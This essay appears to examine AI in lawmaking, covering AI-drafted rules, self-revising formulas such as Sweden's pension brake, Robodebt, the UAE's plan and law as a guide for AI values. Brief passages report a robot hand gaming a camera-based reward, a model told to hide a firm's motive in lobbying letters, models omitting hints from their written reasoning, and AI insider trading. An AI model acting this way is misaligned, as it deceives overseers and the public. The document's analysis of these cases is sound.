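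The Administrative Procedure Act does not require an agency to name the software it used to word a proposal, and courts usually let agencies keep internal drafts out of the record. But the whitefish case gives critics a good argument for seeing any AI analysis on which a rule depends. Lazar's publicity requirement would also cover the instructions given to the drafting model, because they show which choices officials made and which they left open.

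### Lessons for delegating to AI

Caputo asks what this body of law can teach people who want AI systems to help govern AI. Legislatures and courts have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do and that may drift from their purpose, for example by serving the industry they regulate. An AI system may pose both problems, so methods that work on agencies might work on it too.

Caputo draws five lessons. First, an expert body can have real power and still be kept under control, though constant interference would waste its expertise. Second, each delegation should have a specific, limited purpose, and some decisions may be unsuitable for delegation, such as the level at which a risk from AI becomes critical and the military use of autonomous AI, where people should decide or at least supervise closely. Third, procedures can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge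 who knows nothing about valves can still check whether the agency answered the engineer. Fourth, the public should take part, because affected people know things that experts don't, and Caputo would require AI systems to address their comments. Fifth, relying on someone more competent is not always a mistake, since Congress could not do all the work of its agencies and remain a representative legislature.

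One of his examples is a company that has to decide which of its AI systems to test most heavily for dangerous behaviour. An AI system might allocate the testers better than a manager would. The company could require that system to explain its allocation and require a person to approve any large change.

The lesson about procedure is the most useful but the least secure. A duty to give reasons restrains officials partly because good reasons are hard to find. An official who has to explain in writing why she is dropping an airbag rule may realise that she can't. A model can write equally persuasive cases for a €6 charge and a €9 charge within a minute, so a well-written explanation is no longer much evidence that anyone has weighed the question. Courts could respond by giving less weight to the writing and more to what is harder to fake, such as data that outsiders can check and specific answers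 to objections.

Caputo is more optimistic. He suggests that researchers may learn to examine a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, which could give the public a better guarantee than human agencies ever have. That may happen, but Anthropic found that models often left a hint they had used out of their written reasoning, which is a reason not to rely on that reasoning alone for now.

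### Is an AI system like an agency?

People can question an official, dismiss her and sue, while with an AI model they can inspect it, run it again and replace it. These remedies overlap less than they seem to, and each set has advantages.

Of the existing legal limits on delegated rule-making, AI drafting weakens judicial review the least. Someone who challenges a federal rule usually sues the agency, and if the challenge succeeds, the court sets the rule aside. As long as the law treats the department as the author of everything it issues, a trucking company can sue the department over a rule drafted by Gemini and seek the same remedy as before.

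Investigators can in some ways learn more from a model than from an official. If a model's instructions included a lobbyist's letter, they can remove the letter and run the model a hundred times to see whether its decision changes, which they cannot do with an official. This works only if the agency has kept the instructions and still has access to the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. However, an official can testify under oath about conversations that left no record, including what the general counsel told her to ignore.

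The biggest difference is between dismissing an official and replacing a model. An official has a career to lose, so the prospect of dismissal affects what she does beforehand. Replacing a model repairs a fault after someone has found it, but there is little reason to expect the prospect of replacement to improve the model's work beforehand. The vendor has money at stake and will try to satisfy its customer, but that customer is the agency, and an agency that wants rules quickly may be satisfied with a tool that never flags problems.

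This makes an agency the wrong comparison for most AI systems in government. An agency has a head whom senators can question and, in most cases, a president can remove. A drafting model is closer to the corporation that prepares projections for the FCC. That arrangement is acceptable because the corporation does narrow work under detailed rules, must ask the FCC about anything the rules don't cover, and cannot put anything into effect by itself. An agency could impose all three conditions on a model. The department's plan, at least as the presenter described it, met only the last. A model that turns a few keywords into most of a safety regulation has a broad task and hardly any instructions, and it fills the gaps without consulting officials.

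Agencies also employ many people who can object, a safeguard that appears in none of the legal tests. The public learned about the Gemini plan partly because six employees were worried enough to talk to a reporter. If the department needs far fewer rule writers, there will be fewer people to notice a dangerous rule and warn others.

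## Can rules that revise themselves stay under democratic control?

An American agency that wants to change a rule has to publish a proposal, answer objections and give reasons that a court can review. A self-revising rule changes without any of these steps, because lawmakers approved the method of revision in advance. This saves time, and for some rules it is harmless. But a rule can change so much between votes that citizens end up living under a version that nobody they elected chose.

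### From price indexation to self-driving laws

The most familiar self-revising rules follow prices. If a law raises a €1,000 pension each January by the previous year's inflation, 3 per cent inflation makes it €1,030. The amount changes every year, but the formula stays as parliament wrote it, and a pensioner can check the result. Even a formula this simple can hide a decision. Weaver (2011), in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, points out that the United States indexes the ceiling on earnings subject to pension payroll tax, which spares politicians the blame for voting to raise it.

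Other formulas respond to the condition of the programme itself. US law has included a weak one for Social Security, the federal pension scheme, since 1983. If the main trust fund falls below 20 per cent of a year's spending, the annual benefit increase follows wages or prices, whichever rose less.

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expect technology to take this much further. Lawmakers have traditionally chosen between rules and standards. A rule such as "pay €6" is clear but ignores differences between cases, while a standard such as "pay a fair share of the congestion you cause" suits each case but leaves drivers unsure what they owe. Casey and Niblett's paper *The Death of Rules and Standards* predicts a new form of law, the micro-directive. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into simple commands for every situation. A driver might see on her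 dashboard that she owes €7.15 for driving her van at 8.40 on a wet Tuesday. The system would revise these commands as new data arrived, and Casey and Niblett have called such laws "self-driving".

Indexation changes only an amount. A self-driving congestion charge could also change how it calculates the amount, each time the vendor retrained the model. The council would still control the goal only if it had stated it exactly, which legislators seldom do. Councillors who want cleaner air and councillors who want money for buses can all vote for a €6 charge without settling their disagreement, but software needs an exact weight for each aim. Requiring councillors to choose those weights in public would improve accountability, though they might well leave the choice to the vendor.

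Barry, Hatfield and Kominers object that people will manipulate the algorithms behind such laws by giving regulators false or incomplete information and by changing their behaviour. For example, if a delivery company knew that October's traffic determined the price until Christmas, it could keep its vans out of the centre that month.

### Sweden's pension brake

No country has a self-driving law of this kind, but Sweden has let a formula cut pensions since the early 2000s, and its parliament has had to decide whether to let the cuts happen. Most of the Swedish state pension is pay-as-you-go, so today's contributions pay today's pensioners. Workers' accounts and pensions normally grow with average wages. Because parliament ruled out higher contributions, pensions have to give way if the scheme runs short. Officials check for a shortfall every year with a balance ratio:

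$$\text{balance ratio} = \frac{\text{contribution asset} + \text{buffer funds}}{\text{pension liability}}$$

The contribution asset is a year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying money in and drawing it out, which was about 32 years in 2008. The buffer funds hold past surpluses, and the liability is everything the scheme owes. When the ratio falls below one, the automatic balancing mechanism, or "brake", reduces the next adjustment:

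$$\text{new pension} = \text{old pension} \times \frac{(1 + w) \times \text{balance ratio}}{1.016}$$

Here *w* is the growth in average wages. The scheme divides by 1.016 because it starts each pension at a higher level, in effect paying 1.6 per cent of yearly growth in advance. Once the ratio rises above one again, pensions grow faster than wages until they return to the level that wages alone would have given them, as the Swedish Pensions Agency's *How the National Pension System Works* explains.

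The designers of Sweden's automatic balance mechanism deliberately kept human judgement out of it. Settergren (2019), in *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism*, writes that they expected people, and rules that relied on people's judgement, to fail under political pressure when pensions had to be cut.

The 2008 financial crisis tested this. The buffer funds lost 21 per cent, and the scheme ended the year with assets of 7,184 billion kronor and liabilities of 7,428 billion, a ratio of 0.9672. Wages were also hardly growing. *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis* (Sundén, 2009) put the resulting cut at 4.6 per cent, due in January 2010, with a general election to follow that September.

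Officials published the ratio in March 2009. The five parties behind the pension reform of the 1990s, which still met in a joint working group, soon agreed to make the cut smaller. The Swedish Government's *Utjämnat värde för buffertfonden vid beräkning av balanstalet* (2009), a bill dated 4 June, replaced the funds' market value on a single date with a three-year average. That raised the ratio from 0.9672 to 0.9826. Under forecasts at the time, a pensioner with 12,000 kronor a month would get 11,725 in January instead of 11,540. Parliament passed the bill in October, and it took effect on 25 November, five weeks before the cut.

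The government argued that pensioners, unlike workers, can rarely make up a loss by earning more. It also admitted that the designers had foreseen the problem. A ministry paper of 1999 had warned that a temporary fall in share prices could set off the brake, but argued for a single date because it was simpler. Most of the organisations the government consulted opposed the change, and many of them said it needed more analysis and would shift money between age groups.

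The change mostly postponed the loss. On Sundén's projections, a pension of 10,000 kronor in 2009 would have been worth the following amounts:

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 9,540 | 9,378 | 9,453 |
| New formula | 9,700 | 9,428 | 9,381 |

Pensions fell in 2010, 2011 and 2014, and according to Settergren, tax cuts softened or fully offset the effect on pensioners' incomes each time. By 2020 the law had changed again, and the formula in the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Mathematical Description of the Balance Ratio* once more uses the funds' value on a single date but applies only a third of any shortfall. With this formula, the ratio of 0.9672 would have become 0.9891, and the cut in 2010 would have been about 2.4 per cent. Nobody has seen how the current formula works in a crisis. The ratio was 1.1695 at the end of 2024, and the funds would have had to lose about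 89 per cent of their value to trigger the brake, according to European Pensions' *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system*.

Sweden's automatic rule did not stop politicians from softening pension cuts the first time it was tested. Weaver and Willén (2014), in *The Swedish pension system after twenty years*, conclude that the reform can last but is not immune to electoral pressure against visible cuts. Germany's government similarly suspended part of its pension formula before the 2009 election, so that pensions rose by 1.1 per cent in 2008 instead of 0.46.

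Democratic control mostly worked in Sweden, though. Elected representatives saw what the formula would do, gave public reasons for changing it, printed the old and new wording side by side, and voted before anyone lost money. They also kept the principle that the scheme must balance, which is why Weaver sees more resilience than weakness in the outcome.

However, Weaver calls the original reform "a masterpiece of political blame-avoidance", because few voters could tell from the formula how much they might lose. The five parties worked out the change among themselves, and Settergren says it is largely unknown whether voters accept the rules.

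Politicians also reacted only to the effect that everyone could see. *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* (Barr and Diamond, 2011) describes less visible ones. In its example, a worker has 1,000 kronor in her account and adds 100 a year. After two years of braking and two of catching up, she has 1,672 kronor, slightly more than the 1,668 she would have had without the brake, a gain that Barr and Diamond call unintended. A pensioner gets a smaller pension for three years and never recovers the difference. The brake also tends to cut low earners' pensions by a larger percentage than high earners'. Whether pensioners should bear more of a crisis than workers is a legislative judgement, but here the outcome was a side effect of the formula.

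### When the software and the statute differ

Sweden's formula was in a statute, so anyone could check the officials' calculations against the law. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the calculations did not follow the law for years.

From 2015, the Australian government used software to look for welfare overpayments. By law, welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office mostly had annual totals, so the software divided a year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight, unless the person proved otherwise. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other half. The software would calculate an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, treat this as unreported income for the months she was on benefits, and send her a bill.

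Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was not consistent with the statute, but the government did not concede this in the Federal Court until November 2019. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

Although Robodebt did not use AI and its averaging method never revised itself, it shows that software can in effect replace a rule without any amendment. Repeal would not have helped the student, because parliament had already enacted the rule she needed. For that rule to help her, someone with power had to notice that the software did not apply it. Members of an appeals tribunal did notice, and from 2017 they ruled against averaging in individual cases. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither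 appealed nor stopped averaging, so the rulings had little effect on anyone else.

This kind of error would be harder to prove in a self-revising charge, because the by-law contains no price to compare with the bill. If the by-law demands only "the least hardship", a court can hardly tell whether a charge of €7.40 breaks it. The council should therefore write some limits that anyone can check against a bill, such as that no driver pays more than €10 a day and that night-shift hospital staff pay nothing. City staff could then work out a sample of bills by hand from the by-law and compare them with the software's.

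### 208 changes between elections

Sweden's formula revises pensions once a year. If the city's software revised the congestion charge every Monday, it would make 208 changes in a four-year term. A committee that reviewed one change a month would examine 48 of them. If a faulty sensor caused a wrong price for a week, the committee would have a 23 per cent chance of examining it.

The council might try to make this safe by capping each change at 2 per cent, which is 12 cents on a €6 charge. But the changes compound:

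$$€6 \times 1.02^{208} \approx €6 \times 61.5 \approx €369$$

The price could double in 35 weeks and reach about 61 times its starting level by the end of the term. Repeated 2 per cent cuts could instead lower it to 9 cents, which would effectively abolish the charge without a repeal vote.

No sensible pricing system would go to either extreme, since hardly anyone would drive into the centre for €369. A slow drift is more plausible. An average rise of 0.5% a week, which is 3 cents at first, would take the price from €6 to about €17 in four years, even though every change the committee examines looks trivial.

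The total change therefore needs its own limit. With the €4 to €10 range the council considered earlier, 26 weekly rises of 2 per cent could still take the price to the ceiling. The software would then have to stop raising it, and anyone who wanted a higher price would have to persuade the council to vote for it.

More frequent reviews would be a poor substitute. Reviewing all 208 changes at two hours each would take 416 hours, and the committee would probably start approving them without scrutiny. It would learn more by comparing the current price each month with the last price councillors voted for. After a year of half-per-cent rises, the difference would be about €1.80 rather than 3 cents.

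Limits on the price do not cover everything the software might change. If the software is allowed to alter exemptions, it might drop the one for night-shift hospital staff, because that exemption weakens the traffic reduction. The price would stay at €6, within every cap, but a nurse who had paid nothing would now pay €6 a shift. The council should not let the software change definitions or exemptions.

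Frequent revision also makes it harder for opponents to campaign. Jefferson feared that laws would change too rarely, but a price revised weekly may change too often for anyone to organise against it. If the council needs ten weeks to amend the by-law, the software will have changed the price ten more times before the amendment takes effect. Voters and opposition candidates need something that stays the same long enough to argue about, so the council should fix the goal, the weights and the range, and change them only by vote.

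### Which safeguards work?

A fixed range is probably the most dependable safeguard because it works even when nobody is paying attention. But a ceiling of €10 may become too low as wages and prices rise, and the council would then have to reconsider it. That is inconvenient for the city's staff but good for democratic control.

Sweden's parliament could act in 2009 because it had about nine months between the publication of the ratio and the cut. A similar delay for the congestion charge would have a drawback, since a price announced four weeks ahead cannot respond to this week's traffic. That drawback may be small. Singapore, which has charged drivers electronically since 1998, has long reviewed its rates about once a quarter. Quarterly revision would give the city 16 changes in a term, few enough for the committee to examine every one. The council should want good evidence that weekly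 changes improve air quality more than quarterly ones before it gives up that scrutiny.

A legislative veto lets elected members cancel a revision. How much control it gives them depends on what happens if they do nothing. Weaver ranks pension formulas by how automatic they are. With the most automatic, the adjustment takes effect unless an extraordinary majority overturns it. Others allow an ordinary law or the executive to stop it, or take effect only if the government ratifies them. With some of the weakest, the government merely has to explain why it has done nothing. A veto over 208 price changes would be nearly worthless, because busy councillors would let almost all of them through. The council could instead let small changes take effect by themselves and require a vote before the price moves more than 10 per cent from the last one it approved. At 2 per cent a week, the fifth rise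 in a row would need that vote. (National law may restrict the choice. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a vote of one chamber alone.)

Canada's pension plan has a rule for deadlock. If federal and provincial ministers cannot agree how to close a long-term funding gap, contributions rise to cover half the gap and pensions stop rising with inflation for three years, unless the Cabinet intervenes. Workers and pensioners share the loss, so neither group gains much when ministers stall.

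The Canadian plan also shows how someone might influence an automatic rule without changing the formula. Weaver recounts that the government dismissed the plan's chief actuary shortly before the first report under the new rules. The actuary said that finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions after early estimates pointed to a small rise in contributions. The government denied that his conclusions played any part in the dismissal. The dispute was over a gap of 0.1 per cent of payroll, and later reports led to no similar disputes. Still, whoever controls the inputs can control the result, so the city should not let the mayor's office or the software vendor run the traffic sensors on its own.

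Sunset clauses work better if the council attaches them to the software's power to revise the price, rather than to the charge itself. If councillors do not renew that power, the price stays at the last figure they approved. This largely meets Madison's objection that a failed renewal leaves people with no law. The power could lapse six months after each election, so that every new majority has to decide whether it still wants the software. Renewal could become a formality, for example if the city no longer has staff who can set a price.

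A public version record would list every price with its dates, the data behind it, the model version, and the name of the official responsible. Residents could then see the drift from €6 to €17 on one page. Showing the calculation on each bill would also help, since Robodebt's averaging would have been easier to challenge if every debt notice had shown the division by 26. With a learned model, the vendor must keep each old version working, or nobody can check how it calculated an earlier price.

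Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, can correct a price quickly, but undoing the effects of the wrong price takes longer. Suppose a faulty sensor keeps the charge at €9 instead of €6 for three weeks, and 40,000 drivers pay it each weekday. The city can correct the price overnight, but it owes €1.8 million in refunds. If a care worker gave up her job in the centre because she could not afford the journey, a refund will not get it back. Rollback is useful only after someone has noticed the error, so the city also needs the range and the delay.

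### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates, where voters cannot replace the government, has the largest plan for law that keeps revising itself. On 14 April 2025, it created a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its cabinet to oversee the use of AI in writing and revising laws. According to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), the plan is to link a database of laws to court judgments and government services, track how each law affects society, and have AI suggest updates. Officials projected that this could make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

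A white paper followed at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Nandkeolyar's *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*, the cabinet's General Secretariat wrote it with the technology company Presight and the consultants PwC. Its central idea is a "digital twin" of the law, "a real-time, virtual mirror of the UAE's entire regulatory system", which would hold all legislation, regulation and case law in machine-readable form. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, users could ask which laws apply to a situation, and the system would look for gaps and conflicts, help draft new laws, and measure their effects against set targets. Policymakers could respond with guidance or "local adjustments" to existing law.

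Under the white paper's scheme, called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, AI would assist and people would have the final say on changes. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects this to include kill switches, audit trails and defined powers for each official. By that description, the UAE plans to have AI recommend changes to the law, the third of the five degrees of automation, but not make them without human approval. It also promises several of the safeguards that the city needs. The twin could also help residents object to laws by making it easier to find out what the law requires of them.

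Few results are available. In January 2026 the government was still developing the system, according to *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), a report by the state news agency, WAM. In it, Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, said an earlier programme had updated 90 per cent of federal legislation, but she presented this as groundwork for the AI system, not its product. The 70 per cent figure is a forecast, and no published evaluation appears to have tested it. The essay *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* questions whether drafting is what slows lawmaking down, since even a small group of monarchs and their advisers takes longer to agree on what a law should do than to write it.

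Al Hammadi said that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". BSA Law's *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025) similarly describes human lawmakers as the source of the system's legitimacy. But human approval makes a revision democratically accountable only if citizens can remove the people who approve it or those who appointed them. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies. Its Federal National Council has forty members, half of them elected by voters whom the rulers select, and it can advise on laws but not block them. An official who approves a bad revision answers to superiors and ultimately to the rulers. The audit trail may show exactly who approved the revision, but residents cannot vote out that official or the rulers.

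Emiratis had no democratic control for AI to take away, but AI may still strengthen their rulers' position. The same essay warns that AI could write separate provisions for thousands of special cases, giving the people who direct it exactly what they want in each one, perhaps without others noticing. Rulers have reasons to correct bad laws, including the wish to keep foreign companies, which can leave. This gives a company some influence over a revision it dislikes, while a labourer whose visa depends on his employer has much less.

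The government has also promised interactive platforms where the public can comment on legislation, which the essay calls the most intriguing part of the plan. People could use them to tell officials about harm that the data miss. In Sweden, however, pensioners made up a large share of the electorate, and the parties that were about to cut their pensions faced an election nine months later, so pensioners did not have to rely on officials being willing to listen.

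## Why do some AI researchers want humans to keep making the law?

Some AI researchers want humans to keep making the law so that AI systems can learn from it how to treat people. They doubt this can work if AI systems have written the law. This concern adds to the reasons citizens already have for wanting lawmakers they can vote out.

### Law as a source of values

These researchers start from alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) describes a robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball. A person watching through a camera rewarded the hand when it appeared to succeed, so it learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which only looked like grasping. Even simple rules are hard to put into code. When 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits, their programs differed significantly in how many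 tickets they issued and for what, even though they used the same driving data.

From there, the argument has six steps:

1. Nobody can specify in advance what an AI system should do in every situation. Legislators and people who sign contracts have the same difficulty, and the law has ways to cope with it, such as standards like "reasonable" that courts apply to new cases.
2. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants may harm everyone else, so it also needs a source of values for society as a whole.
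3. That source needs a credible way to find out what people value, a legitimate way to combine their views, and a way to keep the result up to date.
4. Democratic law has all three. Ethical theories, surveys and the beliefs of AI developers do not.
5. AI systems should therefore learn society's values mainly from the law.
6. If AI systems also shape the law, they will partly be learning from their own output, so people must go on making it.

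The argument depends mostly on step 4. Nay's *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* gives six reasons for preferring law to ethics. For example, philosophers have not settled on one theory, and no court tests their theories on real disputes. The most important reason here is that even if developers agreed on an ethical theory, they would have no accepted procedure for revising it, whereas law "is formally revised to reflect the evolving will of citizens". Someone who dislikes a statute can also complain to an elected representative. Nay ranks opinion polls second to legislation because polls cover only prominent issues and their results depend heavily on wording, while legislators who misjudge the public can lose their jobs.

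Nay, who now runs a legal AI company, concludes that setting legal precedent should be "exclusively reserved for the democratic governmental systems expressing uniquely human values". His definition of setting precedent includes proposing and enacting legislation, issuing agency rules, publishing judicial opinions and systematically enforcing the law.

### Lobbying without a lobbyist

An AI system can influence the law without being a legislator. Nay (2023) suggests in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* that this influence may begin with lobbying. He had a now-obsolete OpenAI model identify bills in Congress that might affect particular companies and write letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for the drug maker Alkermes supported a bill to let Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, negotiate drug prices. Nay then told the model that the company wanted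 profits and instructed it to hide this motive behind broader reasons. The second letter praised the bill's goals but asked officials to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing when setting prices.

A human lobbyist could have written the same letter. But Nay expects companies to supervise such systems less and less, because automation is cheaper and faster. Many systems could then push policy in directions that neither citizens nor the companies' own lobbyists would have chosen. He calls this a "slow drift", which doesn't require any AI system to have goals of its own. The systems might write to officials, alter legislators' impressions of what voters think, or try to change voters' minds. In a shorter essay from the same month, *Large Language Models as Lobbyists* (2023), Nay warns that significant AI influence on law would corrupt the only democratically legitimate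 process for aligning AI with society.

In the known cases, people still chose the aims. Philip Morris and the opponents of California's gas-appliance plan used AI to produce comments, which is ordinary lobbying at a lower cost. Nay thinks the lower cost could help charities and individual citizens more than rich organisations. He also says campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model can write.

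### A model of the loop

A simple model shows why it matters how much of the law AI reproduces. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose lawmakers revise the law in rounds, and AI reproduces a share *a* of the old law each time, while the rest follows what the public now values:

$$\text{new law} = a \times \text{old law} + (1-a) \times \text{current public values}$$

If public values shift once and then stay put, each round multiplies the gap between the law and those values by *a*. After *t* rounds, the share of the gap that remains is $a^t$:

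| | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| *a* = 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 35% |

Suppose the city's residents used to favour a €6 charge and now favour €10. After five revisions, the charge is €9.88 if *a* is 0.5 but only €7.64 if *a* is 0.9. With one revision in each four-year term, five revisions take twenty years, slightly longer than Jefferson thought any law should last.

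In this version, the law always catches up in the end. It never does if the AI system also has a slight leaning of its own. Suppose the system adds an amount *b* to the old price each time it reproduces it. The gap then settles at the point where another round leaves it unchanged:

$$\text{gap} = a \times (\text{gap} + b), \quad\text{so}\quad \text{gap} = \frac{ab}{1-a}$$

If *b* is 10 cents, the permanent gap is 10 cents when *a* is 0.5 and 90 cents when *a* is 0.9. A leaning too small to notice in a single revision can therefore have a much larger effect once the system learns from its own earlier work.

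Even without AI, *a* would be above zero, because human lawmakers copied old statutes and lobbyists' bills long before chatbots existed. Ryan Calo worries that language models pull new bills towards past practice. In the model, this means that AI raises *a*, which is plausible but hard to measure. AI could also make revision easier and therefore more frequent. If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 but the council revises the charge twice as often, the gap closes about as fast as before, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

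The model treats public values as independent of AI, which leaves out a more troubling possibility. If people form their opinions by asking chatbots trained on existing law, the law might closely match public opinion because AI had influenced both.

### From one argument to a research field

In 2026, Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and fifteen other researchers set out a broader and more modest programme in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They treat law as a "lower bound" for AI behaviour, necessary but not sufficient, and describe three ways to use it. AI systems could comply with legal rules, for example by not trading shares on inside information. They could use judges' methods to interpret vague instructions such as "respect privacy". Developers could also copy legal relationships, for example by giving an AI assistant something like a trustee's duty of loyalty.

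AI lawmaking mainly threatens the plan to use the content of the law to guide AI. A trustee's duty of loyalty would remain a good pattern for an AI assistant even if software drafted next year's tax code. But the law's content is also the part that citizens vote to change.

*Legal Alignment* presents this changeability as an advantage because amendments and repeals "automatically" update the target, but they do not automatically update the AI system. If parliament repeals a rule, a model that learned it in training may still follow it unless the model looks up the current law or its developer intervenes. The system would then keep treating citizens as it did before they won the vote. The paper acknowledges that developers will have to keep their legal data and tests current, and that legislation often reacts too late to new technology.

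The paper compares AI's influence on the rules for AI to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to restrain it. For example, a legislator's aide might ask a chatbot to draft a bill on AI safety. The company that trained the chatbot would have to obey the resulting law, and its training choices would have influenced the first draft, perhaps without anyone intending it. Ted Lieu's 2023 resolution on AI, which ChatGPT wrote, was a harmless early example.

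### Citizens as authors

AI companies write most of the principles that guide their models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model learns to judge and revise its answers against a written list of principles. According to *Legal Alignment*, the original list for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, though Anthropic has since replaced it.

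*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) argues that publishing the principles an AI is trained on makes it more open to debate but cannot make it legitimate, because no political community chose them. Abiri proposes that citizens write the principles instead. After a public education campaign, anyone could contribute through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then draft the text, largely in private so that they could bargain candidly. Finally, the public would debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps by referendum. The country's most powerful models, both private and public, would have to be trained on the final text.

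A special court would hear complaints and build up precedents. If a lending system refused qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than similar white applicants, the court's ruling would become training material for later models. Abiri accepts that courts could not make companies constantly retrain models already in use, so a successful complaint might change only the next generation of models.

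This proposal would fill a gap in Nay's argument, because ordinary law leaves many questions about AI behaviour open. It would also meet his demand for human authorship, provided the small drafting group did not delegate its work to a chatbot. But it faces serious practical obstacles. Global companies may not want a different model for each country, and small countries may be unable to make them comply. In the United States, requiring companies to train models on official principles might count as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Abiri leaves these problems unresolved and calls the scheme a thought experiment.

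### Is law a good teacher?

Laws reflect unequal power, and Nay concedes that they do not combine people's values perfectly, but he argues that every other source of values is worse. He also wants researchers to work out how to weight laws by how well they express people's current views, allowing for historical injustice. But someone would have to decide which laws are unjust and by how much, using a moral standard from outside the law. Nay turned to law because people could not agree on such a standard.

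The argument also has to account for old laws that survive mainly because they are hard to repeal. Nay suggests that newer statutes may be better evidence of current attitudes. That seems right when the older statute is a neglected one from 1950, but a general preference for new laws would favour whoever won the last election.

Many wrongs, such as lying to a friend or making a child cry, are usually legal, so the law alone would give an AI system no reason to avoid them. Nay would let users add their own ethical framework, and treating the law as a "lower bound" also leaves room for other sources of values. These replies are sensible, but they weaken the claim that law is the only legitimate source of values, because some values would have to come from elsewhere.

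Lawmaking settles conflicts between people's values, which other records of those values do not. A capable AI system might learn what statutes leave out from novels, history and ordinary conversation, which contain far more about what people care about. But novels about commuting and asthma would not determine who should pay €6 to drive into the city. A council vote does, and the losers know how to reopen the question.

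An AI system can know the law and still break it. *Legal Alignment* notes that some AI systems have already engaged in insider trading. Keeping lawmaking human does not help solve that problem, and only protects the quality of the laws that an obedient system would follow.

Nay limits his argument to democratic law, but authoritarian states make law too. He takes comfort in the spread of democracy, which doesn't help people in countries that remain undemocratic. *Legal Alignment* holds that a well-aligned system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, and suggests international human rights as a possible guide. It considers other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it. A system that chose for itself which laws to follow could undermine the principle that the law applies equally to everyone. In the United Arab Emirates, where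 residents cannot vote their lawmakers out, statutes are weak evidence of public values whoever drafts them, so the argument gives little reason to prefer a human drafter there.

### Drafting or deciding?

Because Nay counts proposing legislation as part of making law, his rule would stop an AI system from recommending a €9 charge even if the council had to vote on it. This is much stricter than Bresciani and Palmirani's test, which depends only on whether people remain free to refuse. Nay's rule is less clear about drafting. He welcomes AI that takes over routine work but does not say when a helpful tool becomes "a key input to the law-making process".

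His own reasoning suggests that an AI system can learn society's values from a law only to the extent that the law records what people or their representatives decided. The €6 price records a decision, because councillors argued about it for three hours. The definition of "resident" passed in the same vote, but it doesn't record a decision about residents who drive leased cars, because no councillor had considered them. A model that learned from that definition would wrongly conclude that the city meant to charge them.

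By this standard, AI may put people's choices into legal language. It may also check the result, as the home-made tool in Estonia did. It should not settle a contested question in a draft that nobody examines. But the ban on proposals looks too broad. If a model suggests exempting night-shift hospital staff and the councillors debate, amend and adopt the idea, the exemption reflects their judgement as much as if a nurse had suggested it.

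The same standard applies to research, because a misleading summary of residents' letters could lead councillors to enact values residents do not hold. The council could keep a public list of which choices its members debated and which they accepted from a draft without discussion. Developers who train models on the by-law could then give the undebated choices less weight, and residents would know which clauses to ask the council to reconsider.

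## Would better laws justify handing legislative judgement to AI?

It is easy to leave contested choices to a council that chooses about as well as a machine would. But suppose the city runs its pricing system alongside the council for ten years. Each year the council votes on the charge, and the system stores the charge and exemptions it would have chosen. When researchers open the files, they find that the system forecast traffic and pollution better than any expert the city consulted, which is more plausible now than it was a few years ago. Most residents also come to think that the system's by-laws would have been fairer than the council's. If we judge a way of governing by the quality of its decisions, as in an epistemic argument, the council should now let the system choose.

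Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, imagines an extreme version of such a system, the "algocrat". It would analyse everything people have digitised, correct for the biases in those records, and govern by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It would know what citizens want but would decide which of their wishes deserve weight. Many philosophers defend democracy because it tends to protect rights, keep the peace and make people prosperous. Lechterman argues that anyone who relies on that defence alone must accept a moral obligation to hand political decisions to an algocrat if it produced better results and engineers had solved the problems of bias and hacking.

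### Raz and the reasons people already have

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed an account of authority in the 1980s, and returned to it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), that seems to support the algocrat. Its central test, which Raz calls the "normal justification thesis", is whether obeying someone helps you act on the reasons you already have. A driver in the city already has reasons not to delay ambulances or pollute a school playground, but from behind the wheel she cannot tell how much her journey adds to either problem. If the system's price brings her closer to doing what those reasons require, she should pay it without redoing the calculation herself.

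Raz adds two conditions. First, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for yourself. An AI system might choose better spouses than people do and still have no authority over whom they marry. Second, people must be able to know that the authority is legitimate, which means forming reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

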